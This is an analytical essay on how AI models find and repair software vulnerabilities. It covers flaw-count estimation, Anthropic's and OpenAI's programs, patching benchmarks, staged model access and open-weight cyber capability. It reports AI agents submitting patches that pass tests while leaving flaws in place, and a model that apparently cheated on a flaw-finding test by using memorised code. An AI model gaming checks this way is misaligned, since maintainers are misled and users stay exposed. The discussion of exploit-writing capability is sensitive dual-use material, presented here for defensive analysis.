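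Neither study could measure how hard people were searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people who contributed security fixes to Mozilla's software and to the web server Tomcat changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A falling count may therefore mean that fewer people were working on the problem. The count also depends on which flaws those people were able to find. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found was in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, and nobody reported it.

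### How often two searchers find the same flaw

One of Rescorla's critics objected in 2004 that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study. A reader commenting on Schneier (2015), *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?*, pointed out that this overlap can matter more than the number of flaws. Patching would help even in a program with a huge number of flaws if attackers and defenders always found the same ones, but it would not help even in a program with few if they never did.

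Researchers published two large estimates in 2017:

| Flaws studied | Share that others also found |
|---|---|
| RAND: 207 secret flaws, within 90 days | 0.87% |
| RAND: the same flaws, within a year | 5.7% |
| RAND: the same flaws, over 14 years | 40% |
| Harvard: Chrome | 10.8% |
| Harvard: Firefox | 14% |
| Harvard: Android | 21.9% |
| Harvard: all products | 12.7% |

The RAND figures come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017). Ablon studied 207 flaws that a private research group had kept secret, nearly all of which the group had found itself, and checked how many became public because someone else had found them. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A steady risk of 5.7% a year would imply an average of about 17 years, but the 5.7% is a median, which gives little weight to years when many flaws became public.

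*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) bases the Harvard figures on more than 2,600 flaws, counting how often two different parties reported the same one. People who hunt for rewards tend to search the same popular products, often with similar tools, so we would expect more overlap among them than with a group that looks for flaws it can keep to itself. The timing also suggests this, since over 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

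Ablon's figures also miss some overlap, because she could compare the group's secret flaws only with publicly known ones. If a foreign intelligence agency had found the same flaw and kept it secret, the figures would not include that match. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar objection and adds that the dataset is small and may be unusual.

The Harvard team at first counted too many duplicates. Cybersecpolitics (2017) checked the data and suspected that many of the Chrome duplicates came from fuzzing. It suggested that working researchers would believe a rate of 5% a year but be suspicious of 20%. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted counting duplicates generated by Google's automated testing system and repeated reports from the same person. The slides for *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues,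 2017) gave 6.2% for Chrome that summer, and the revised paper gave 10.8% in October. The revised paper still counts a match between Google's testing system and an outsider. Decisions about what to count changed the Chrome estimate by more than two-thirds.

A low rate does not prove that flaws are dense. Ablon notes that they may simply be hard to find.

### From overlap to an estimate of the stock

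Biologists estimate how many frogs live in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked frogs turn up in a second catch. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggested estimating the number of flaws the same way.

Suppose one searcher finds 100 flaws in a program and another finds 80, with 20 in common. The first searcher found 20 of the second's 80, or a quarter. If the 80 are typical of all the flaws in the program, the first searcher's 100 are a quarter of the total:

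total = 100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400

Together they have found 160 different flaws, so 240 are left. But this assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. The same results could come from a program with 1,800 flaws:

| | Flaws in the program | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Hard | 1,750 | 70 | 50 | 2 |
| Total | 1,800 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

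Almost all of the overlap comes from the 50 easy flaws, which makes the searchers seem to have covered far more of the program than they have. Geer describes a remedy from research on design reviews: estimate each group separately. That gives 30 × 30 ÷ 18 = 50 easy flaws and 70 × 50 ÷ 2 = 1,750 hard ones, both of which are correct. But the estimate for the hard flaws depends on only two matches, and with one match it would be 3,500. Somebody also has to sort the flaws by difficulty, which nobody can do reliably for kinds of flaws that no one has found yet.

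The searchers also have to work independently. If two of them use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. It will be too high if they divide the files between them, because their findings will rarely overlap.

OpenAI has published one overlap of this kind. Its tool Codex Security independently found weaknesses that matched four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a small program that helps devices on a network find internet addresses. By the frog method, Codex Security had found about two-thirds of all the flaws in dnsmasq. But six flaws is a tiny sample, probably made up mostly of flaws that are easy to find, and a company is more likely to publicize a good match than a bad one.

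Maintainers usually fix one searcher's flaws before the next searcher starts, so there is often no overlap to count. Geer describes another method for that case, which uses the drop in the catch between two equal periods:

total = first catch² ÷ (first catch − second catch)

For OpenBSD's original flaws, this gives 58² ÷ (58 − 28), or about 112. Ozment and Schechter's model implies about 130, so the two methods roughly agree. Both assume that the searchers in the second period are no better than those in the first.

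### What the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger measure

VulnCheck reported that the duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 on September 8, 2026 to 1,670 on November 2. As explained earlier, Anthropic uses this label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, so the increase isn't evidence of outsiders independently finding the same flaws, which would suggest that AI searchers were starting to run out of new ones.

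Anthropic explains that it discovered many findings it had already reported were duplicates, labelled them and stopped counting them. It did the labelling in those two months, but its models may have made the repeated finds much earlier. The increase therefore doesn't show that the models suddenly began to repeat themselves either. Herr and Schneier had to correct the same kind of mistake in 2017, after counting repeated reports from one source as independent discoveries.

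Flaws that outsiders already knew about are recorded in two other ways. Some have a "duplicate" verdict on their own page, and others are among the withdrawn entries, which rose from 245 to 419. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding or edits the details, so the increase can't be used to count rediscoveries.

The duplicates allow a rough estimate of the stock that Anthropic's models can reach. If every flaw is equally easy to find, n finds from a stock of N flaws should include this many different ones:

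different flaws = N × (1 − e^(−n/N))

Anthropic had 5,087 reported findings left after it removed the duplicates. If it had reported all 1,670 duplicates, then 6,757 findings produced 5,087 different flaws, which implies a total of about 11,300 flaws. More than half would still be unreported. The true number could be much higher, because the models find easy flaws repeatedly and may never find some hard ones. It could also be lower, because Anthropic removes many duplicates before reporting, and the ledger doesn't include those. The estimate is good evidence only that the models can still find more flaws.

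Outside rediscovery does seem to be increasing. Anthropic says it is seeing a higher rate, its main reason for shortening its disclosure deadlines, but it gives no figure. In one clear case of rediscovery, Calif and Wiz both found the same critical PHP flaw. In the early trial of OSS Scanner, testers classed 11 of 97 findings (11%) as real but already known or repeated. That share is close to the Harvard estimate of 12.7%, but it may include flaws that the same model reported twice.

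### Why each further flaw costs more

In 2020, Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk published experiments in which they ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, they found the same flaws in about half the time. But to find a steadily growing number of new flaws in the same time, they needed exponentially more machines.

Further flaws tend to cost more to find because some are much less likely than others to turn up in any one attempt. Suppose a program has 20 flaws that each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of finding, 20 with a chance of 1 in 100, 20 with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and so on. Every tenfold increase in the number of attempts then finds about 20 more flaws. At $20 an attempt, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 costs an extra $18,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 costs an extra $180,000 and still finds only about 20 more.

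This carries over to language models as long as people keep running the same model in the same way, because each run also has a fixed chance of success. At some point, finding another flaw costs more than it is worth to either side. Attackers face the same rising cost, so a defender only has to find the flaws that an attacker could afford to find. The defender has to find all of those, though, because an attacker needs just one.

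A better model raises the chance that each run finds a flaw. If each run becomes ten times as likely to find any of the harder flaws, 1,000 runs find about what 10,000 did before. Some flaws also become easy to find because a model can read the code. Fuzzers kept missing the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw because so few inputs trigger it, but a model that reads the code doesn't have to hit one of those inputs by chance. The rarity of the inputs that trigger a flaw is therefore a poor guide to how hard the flaw is to notice in the code, although flaws in subtle code can be hard for a reader to notice too.

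OpenAI's two searches of Linux show how large the effect can be. The second cost 2.4 times as much as the first and found 5.7 times as many exploitable flaws. If the only change had been that each further flaw cost more to find, it would have found less than 2.4 times as many. Böhme and Falk's result probably holds until the next model arrives, which then makes many of the expensive flaws cheap to find again.

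### Can Mozilla find all of Firefox's flaws?

Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. This is plausible because attackers have long benefited from flaws that were too expensive for defenders to find in bulk, and a browser contains a limited amount of code. If a model can find every flaw that a skilled attacker could, Mozilla can run it on each version and fix those flaws, leaving attackers with little to use.

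The evidence so far shows that Mozilla can fix a great many flaws, but not that few remain. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 148. Later in 2026, GPT-6 Cyber found further flaws, including 81 that Mozilla rated high-severity. If few flaws had remained after the Mythos search, a new model should have found only a few serious ones. However, some of the 81 may have been in code written after that search.

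Linux shows the same pattern. OpenAI found 166 exploitable flaws in July and 948 in October. Applying Geer's method for a shrinking catch gives 166² ÷ (166 − 948), or minus 35 flaws. The answer is absurd because the method assumes that the searchers stay equally good, and the second search used a stronger model and more money. Peter Gerdes had warned about this problem in a comment on Schneier's 2015 post. He wrote that a bug is hard to find only relative to the tools of the time, and that he saw no way to allow for future progress in an estimate.

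Curl comes closest to running out of serious flaws. After Mythos Preview and Codex Security had stopped finding anything in it, AISLE and OSS Scanner together still found about a dozen vulnerabilities, all of which curl's maintainers rated as low severity. One system's failure to find anything is therefore poor evidence that a program has no flaws left, but several systems finding only minor flaws is fairly good evidence that few serious flaws remain that current models can find. Getting Linux to the same point would take far more work, because it has tens of millions of lines of code and curl has only about 178,000.

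### New code adds new flaws

Even if Mozilla found every flaw in today's Firefox, its developers would keep changing the code. OpenBSD's history shows that new code can contain as many flaws as old code. People reported 5.8 flaws per million lines in the original version within four years of its release. Ozment and Schechter's figures work out to about 6.2 per million for the code added in the next seven versions. The true rate for new code was probably higher, because they counted some renamed files as new code.

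In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became more secure with time as repairs reduced the number of old flaws, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

AI lets developers write much more code, so the number of new flaws will rise unless each line becomes safer. Geer (2019) cites an estimate by the security firm Veracode of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. At that rate, a million new lines would contain 100 flaws, about 15 times the number people had reported per million lines of OpenBSD. The two figures come from different kinds of software and different ways of searching, but the gap suggests that the care taken in writing code with AI matters at least as much as the amount written.

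Developers can also use AI to search new code before they release it. The flaw that Big Sleep found in SQLite never reached an official release for that reason. If such a search caught 90 of the 100 flaws in a million new lines, only 10 would reach users. A project could then write ten times as much code and release no more flaws than it would have without the search.

Mozilla can afford to do this for every version of Firefox. A shop owner who uses an AI tool to write a booking website probably won't, and may not know that the site needs a maintainer. Attackers can still use the same models to search the site for flaws from outside. As more people create software this way, flaws could become rare in Firefox and curl while the total number worldwide keeps growing.

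## Can AI write the fixes as fast as it finds the flaws?

AI companies now offer models to repair software flaws as well as find them. A model can often write a patch in minutes, but confirming that the patch is correct takes longer.

### How automatic repair works

Meta (2025) divides the repair of a crash into four steps: studying the crash report and the code, finding the root cause, changing the code and checking the change. An early Google system that used a language model to repair crashes fixed only 15% of those in Google's own collection.

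Current tools repeat these steps in a loop. An agent working on Pictor would load the sample image to confirm the crash, trace the bad value back through the code, write a change and rebuild the program. It would then load the image again and run Pictor's test suite, a set of small checks that ordinary pictures still load correctly. If anything failed, the agent would read the error message and try again. Once everything passed, a person would review the patch and decide whether to merge it into the project's code.

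A patch can pass all automatic checks and leave the flaw in place. Suppose Pictor's file reader passes the size stated in a file to two functions, one that copies color pictures and one that copies gray ones. The sample image is in color, so the memory-error detector reports the crash in the color function, and the agent adds a size check there. The sample no longer crashes, and the test suite passes because it contains only valid pictures. But a gray picture with a false size still overflows the memory, and an attacker who reads the patch will know to try one. The check belongs in the file reader, where it would protect both functions.

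The agent could also have made both functions ignore any data beyond the stated size. Nothing would overflow, but the hospital's viewer might show part of a scan as if it were the whole. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the standard term "plausible" for a patch that passes every test but may not fix the flaw.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real flaw in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. When a command has 15 or more inputs, mruby's compiler is supposed to pack them into a list, but because of one wrong number it sometimes left 15 inputs unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the command then treated one of the inputs as the address of a list and read the wrong memory. The developers corrected the compiler, while an AI agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the input was a list. After the agent's fix,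 a similar command could still read the wrong memory, and if the input happened to be a list, mruby silently used the wrong values.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects, and wrote most of them for the contest so that models could not have seen the answers in training. The seven finalists, from 42 entrants, had built systems that searched and repaired the code for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams earned up to 6 points for a correct patch and up to 2 for proving that a flaw existed.

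DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results:

| | Final, all teams together |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Found | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |

A year earlier, in the semifinal, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Zhang and colleagues later reported that the teams found 25 real flaws in the final and patched 12, or about half, compared with 80% of the planted flaws they found there.

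DARPA also reported a cost of about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, from the security firm that came second, defines this as the cost of one success of any kind, including just proving that a flaw exists, so it isn't the cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That figure is too high for a patch alone, because the money also paid for the search and for several teams to repair the same flaws.

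Several systems stalled or failed partway through, so the results may understate what the models could do. But many of the flaws were fairly ordinary. When Zhang and colleagues gave the crashing inputs to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws. Seven flaws in Java programs were not repaired by any system. Four of them were infinite loops, which give an agent little information about where the fault is.

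The final also showed how much automatic repair depends on good tests. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a repair system that took part. The system got 27 of 28 patches right for planted flaws, but only 4 of 14 for other flaws, which had no tests of their own.

### How often the patches are right

Of the 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check, Zhang and colleagues judged 20 (38%) to be wrong. Team Atlanta, which had won the competition, repeated the experiment with newer models in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) and reviewed the patches by hand. The best agents now correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, and the share of passing patches that were wrong had fallen to about 20%.

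At those rates, AI agents given 100 such flaws would produce about 89 patches that pass the checks, but 18 of those would be wrong. A maintainer who merged them all unread would close 18 reports without a proper repair. The most common error, which Team Atlanta found in 55 of 145 wrong patches, was changing what the program normally does. Another 38 suppressed the crash without removing its cause. In one challenge, many agents still relied on a length supplied by the attacker's message, much like Pictor's original mistake.

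PatchBench is a harder test. It has 213 flaws, each with a cause away from the point where the program crashes. Shen and colleagues used fuzzing to generate other inputs that trigger each flaw. They also compared the patched program's output on valid inputs with the output of a version whose repair they had checked by hand.

| Result | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Average of 11 agents |
|---|---|---|
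| The original input no longer crashes the program | 97.2% | 83.1% |
| Related inputs no longer crash it either | 81.7% | 65.9% |
| The program also still behaves correctly | 59.2% | 45.3% |

When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw, the best agent's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. No tool identifies successful repair attempts as reliably as the memory-error detector identifies successful attempts to find flaws. Comparing several patches helps a little. Team Atlanta had a model choose among patches from three agents, and its choice was usually at least as good as the best single agent's work.

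The 59% is probably too low for typical flaws, because PatchBench leaves out flaws whose cause the crash report points to. GPT-5.6 Sol is also older than the GPT-6 Cyber model that OpenAI used on Linux in October. However, about 7% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause in place. *CodeMechanic* (2026) manually audited 51 passing patches from its own repair system and found that 34 were acceptable and only 17 matched the developers' repair.

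### How many patches maintainers accept

OpenAI and Trail of Bits started a repair program called Patch the Planet in June 2026. Trail of Bits engineers spend a week on each project with OpenAI's models, check every finding by hand and write patches with the maintainers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 37 merged patches after the first weeks. The totals published since by Trail of Bits cover 72 codebases:

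| Stage | Issues | Share of reported issues |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,055 | 100% |
| Patch written | 679 | 33% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |
| Patch still open | 207 | 10% |
| No patch yet | 1,376 | 67% |

Maintainers have merged 70% of the patches. Since merged and open patches add up to exactly 679, either maintainers have rejected none or Trail of Bits doesn't count rejected ones. The 70% reflects the combined work of models and experienced engineers, so maintainers would probably merge a smaller share of patches from models working alone.

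Two-thirds of the issues have no patch, even though these engineers have some of the best models available. Some maintainers may prefer to write their own fixes, but such a large share suggests that repair still takes substantial work. Patch the Planet still compares well with Anthropic's program, in which maintainers had fixed 12% of reported findings by November. Anthropic does not separate the fixes its models wrote from those people wrote.

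Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Google's repair agent, CodeMender, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. In July 2026 Google connected it to OSS-Fuzz, so maintainers of C and C++ projects can receive a patch with the report of a memory error. Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing* that many AI-written patches take up more of maintainers' time than they save. CodeMender therefore sends nothing to projects that restrict AI code, and Google engineers review each patch before it goes out.

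### Which stages AI speeds up

Pictor's volunteers have 12 hours a week and need eight of them to assess a report. Suppose writing the fix takes another three hours and testing and releasing it takes one, so they can fix one flaw a week. If AI writes the fix at once and a volunteer takes an hour to review it, each flaw takes 10 hours, so they fix 1.2 a week. The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, is:

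speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s ÷ f]

Here, s is the share of the work that AI affects, and f is how many times faster AI makes that share. For Pictor, s is a quarter, so even instant fixes that needed no review would make the volunteers only a third faster. If AI also cut assessment from eight hours to two, they could fix three flaws a week.

A small project therefore has the most to gain from AI in assessment, but the evidence that AI can take over this work is mixed. In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams could judge 13 alerts from static analysis tools, 8 real and 5 false. Two teams whose systems relied mainly on a language model's judgment got 10 and 9 right. Newer models are better, but OpenAI still had engineers check every Patch the Planet finding because its models produce many false positives. One maintainer told Trail of Bits that other AI reports are usually right about the bug but almost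 always wrong about the project's security model.

AI can also help with review and testing. For Chrome, Google has one agent propose several fixes, a "critic" agent choose among them, and other agents write new tests. Running a fuzzer on the patched program can also expose incomplete fixes. But if an agent misunderstands what Pictor should do with an oversized picture, it may write a test that passes when Pictor does the wrong thing, so somebody who knows the program has to specify the correct behavior.

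Writing patches faster helps least with releasing the fix. The fix still has to be backported to older versions, included in product updates and installed on the hospital's maintenance night. A wrong patch that reaches the hospital can also break the viewer.

### Catching flaws before release

A flaw that developers catch before release needs none of those later steps. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web scripts, and three were fixed within days of entering the code. The Hacker News reported that Codex Security had scanned 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to a program) in its month of searching. That works out to about one high or critical finding per 106 commits, though some of the flaws may have been in older code. At that rate, a project with 100 commits a week would get about one such finding a week, which even a small team might manage.

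Models seem particularly good at checking recent changes. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the teams found 22 planted flaws that ordinary fuzzing had missed. Fifteen of those were in challenges limited to a recent change, which narrowed the search. But scanning before release can't catch flaws that only a later, better model would find, so projects will need to scan old code again.

### What memory-safe languages leave behind

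Another way to prevent flaws is to write programs in a memory-safe language. C and C++ let a program write past the memory it has reserved, but Rust, Go and Java normally prevent this. If Pictor were written in Rust, the oversized picture would cause an error instead of overwriting memory. An attacker might still be able to crash the thumbnail server, but could not use this flaw to run commands on it.

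Anthropic had listed about 95 public CVEs from its program by November 2, and roughly two-thirds were memory errors. Rewriting the affected programs in a memory-safe language could have prevented most of those errors. Memory errors probably make up a different share of flaws in software overall, because Anthropic's early searches concentrated on them.

The remaining third includes some of the worst flaws on the list. One, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, let a stranger become an administrator of Rocket.Chat, a messaging system, without logging in. The flaw that attackers exploited in Ghost let them run a malicious database query. wolfSSL is written in C, but a Rust version with the same faulty steps would have accepted the same forged certificates.

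Rust does not eliminate memory errors entirely either. Anthropic's models found a high-severity memory error in Firecracker, which is written mostly in Rust and keeps virtual machines separate on a shared computer. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in marked sections of code, and they often need to do so in software that works directly with memory.

A rewrite can also introduce new flaws. Agents often change a program's behavior by accident when they repair a few lines, and a rewrite replaces every line. Google DeepMind says CodeMender can rewrite existing code to remove whole classes of flaw, which may be safer than translating an entire program. Google's *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026) says Chrome's developers are also working on barriers between parts of the browser, so that a flaw in one part does less damage.

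### Will repair keep up with search?

Chrome is the optimists' best example. Android Authority reported that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. By late July, the year's total had passed 1,800, according to SecurityWeek. The same models that found the bugs helped fix them, and Team Atlanta's results show that repair is improving quickly. If the share of wrong patches halves again, maintainers could reasonably spend much less time on each patch.

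AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, replies that Google published no figures on how many of these fixes it had to undo or how many broke something else. Google also hasn't said how many known bugs remain unfixed. The Chrome figures are good evidence that a company can produce many more fixes, but they don't show that the fixes are as reliable as before or that the backlog is shrinking.

Like Mozilla, and unlike volunteer projects, Google has paid developers to review each fix. It also has extensive tests and can send updates directly to users. Anthropic is offering $35 million in model credits to organizations that help open-source maintainers, according to SecurityWeek, but its Claude Security tool still requires a person to approve every fix. The model's developer does not take over the maintainer's responsibility for a patch that breaks, for example, a hospital's software.

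Google's engineers now do part of this checking for CodeMender's patches, but Kilian and Ingram describe the engineers' review as temporary. When it ends, maintainers will have to do that checking themselves unless the automatic tests have become good enough to replace it.

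## Do defenders get a head start, and how long does it last?

Even when AI writes the patches, maintainers need time to check and release them. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to provide that time through staged access, in which selected defenders get their strongest models first and everyone else gets them months later or not at all.

The argument assumes that attackers will eventually get a model as good as today's best. If defenders have one several months earlier, they can find the flaws it is able to find and repair them before an attacker goes looking with a similar model. A particular machine benefits only if:

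time to find + time to fix + time to install < head start

The people with early access also have to be able to repair the software, and the model must not leak.

Anthropic worried mostly about exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. The independent developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the restriction although it shut him out. He conceded that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to attract attention. But maintainers of Linux and curl had recently described a sudden improvement in AI reports, and OpenBSD's code history showed that the code around the newly repaired flaw was about 27 years old.

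### Who got in and who was left out

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

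Starting with large suppliers made sense because a fix to Windows or Linux protects people who will never use the model. But the ten companies among the partners are all American, and none runs a hospital or a water system. Smaller open-source projects, such as Pictor, could apply through a separate program.

OpenAI also requires organizations to register before using its models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company released GPT-6 Cyber only to approved defenders.

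On October 6, Anthropic widened its own program so that security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, which include newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1. By then, anyone could download a Chinese model that came close to the original Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Defenders can lose their head start when someone steals the model, a rival secretly builds a comparable one, or a developer releases an equally good open-weight model, which attackers can use without anyone's permission. The open-weight release is the easiest of these to measure.

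The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an estimate of this delay in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model with a closed model that performs about equally well, and counts the months between their releases. (A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's service.)

AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 were suitable for someone with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest eight would normally require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, so it was four months behind. This held at every level of difficulty. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro,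 was five months behind. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

The lag was longer in simulated attacks on whole networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

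AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks, because it has only a few simulated networks. The networks also had no defenders who might notice an attack. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

A four-month lag means that open-weight models are now as good as closed models were four months ago. They may take more or less than four months to match today's best closed model, because progress can speed up or slow down. Mythos Preview was a large jump, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will make a similar one. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

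### GLM-5.3 arrives after 129 days

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14, which was 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai planned to hold back the weights (the parameters people need to run the model) for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. That would put the public release at about August 28.

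In its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai compares it with its predecessor and with closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 2 hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in 6 hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen identify Anthropic's model as Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Only vetted organizations can use Mythos 5. Z.ai labels the column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". If that means a weaker model took over whenever the safeguards blocked a request, Mythos 5 would probably score higher than Fable 5 does in the table.

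GLM-5.3 leads by about ten flaws out of 1,507 on CyberGym, which only requires a model to cause a crash, and that lead is too small to matter. It is clearly behind on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview and found them much closer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives their figures. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in Chrome's script engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. In a test on 100 tasks from other open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 had scored zero on that test. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview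 are so small that they could easily be chance.

As Vonk points out, Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. CAISI has no such interest. According to Vonk, it also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, but put it about four months behind the best US models. In CAISI's tests on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best US model scored 44.4%. Epoch AI's estimate is longer, at six to seven months. It comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of several hacking tests.

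The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-step attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model.

Irregular also asked the model to find flaws that had been deliberately added to open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. A model that remembers the original code can find an added flaw by noticing what has changed. Memory doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original, so such tests can exaggerate how well a model finds zero-days.

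### Why exploiting can spread more slowly than finding

Two models can be fairly close at finding flaws and far apart at exploiting them, because a working exploit often needs several steps and one failure can ruin it. Suppose one model gets each step right 90% of the time and another 70% of the time. If finding a flaw takes one step, they succeed in 90% and 70% of attempts. If exploiting it takes five steps, they succeed in 59% and 17% of attempts.

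The available training material may also help defenders. Open-source projects publish their fixes, so an AI developer can collect thousands of known flaws to train a model on. People who write reliable exploits have more reason to keep them secret.

The first tests used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were too easy, and harder ones came later. Epoch AI explains that scores on the first tests were close to the maximum, so those tests barely showed how much better Mythos Preview was at exploits.

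The gap in exploit-writing can also close quickly, because a model that improves from 70% to 90% on each of five steps more than triples its chance of completing all five. In the two months between Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, the model's score rose by 7 points on CyberGym and by 30 on ExploitBench. Both versions use the same base model, so the improvement came from further training. Z.ai says the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected.

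The difference matters because defenders can repair a flaw without writing an exploit for it. A model that matches the best at finding flaws but is worse at exploiting them is therefore more useful to a maintainer than to someone hunting for zero-days. With N-days, the public fix already shows an attacker where the flaw is, so the attacker only has to write the exploit. In one of Anthropic's tests, Vonk reports, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. The hospital that takes 105 days to install a fix depends on exploits being difficult to write, so it becomes more exposed as they get cheaper.

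### What defenders could do in that time

Anthropic's disclosure rules at the time allowed 90 days for a fix and another 45 before the full details came out. The table shows how those periods compare with the head start, for a flaw that Anthropic reported on the day it announced the model:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
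| July 6 | Maintainer's deadline for a fix | 90 |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| August 20 | Full details, if the fix came on the last day | 135 |
| About August 28 | Anyone can download GLM-5.3 | 143 |

The head start was just long enough to cover the whole disclosure period for the earliest reported flaws. It was too short for flaws reported after mid-April, and those reported after May 30 had not reached their 90-day deadline when GLM-5.3 became public. By May 22, Anthropic had sent less than a third of its November total, so most of its reports came after May 30 or only shortly before.

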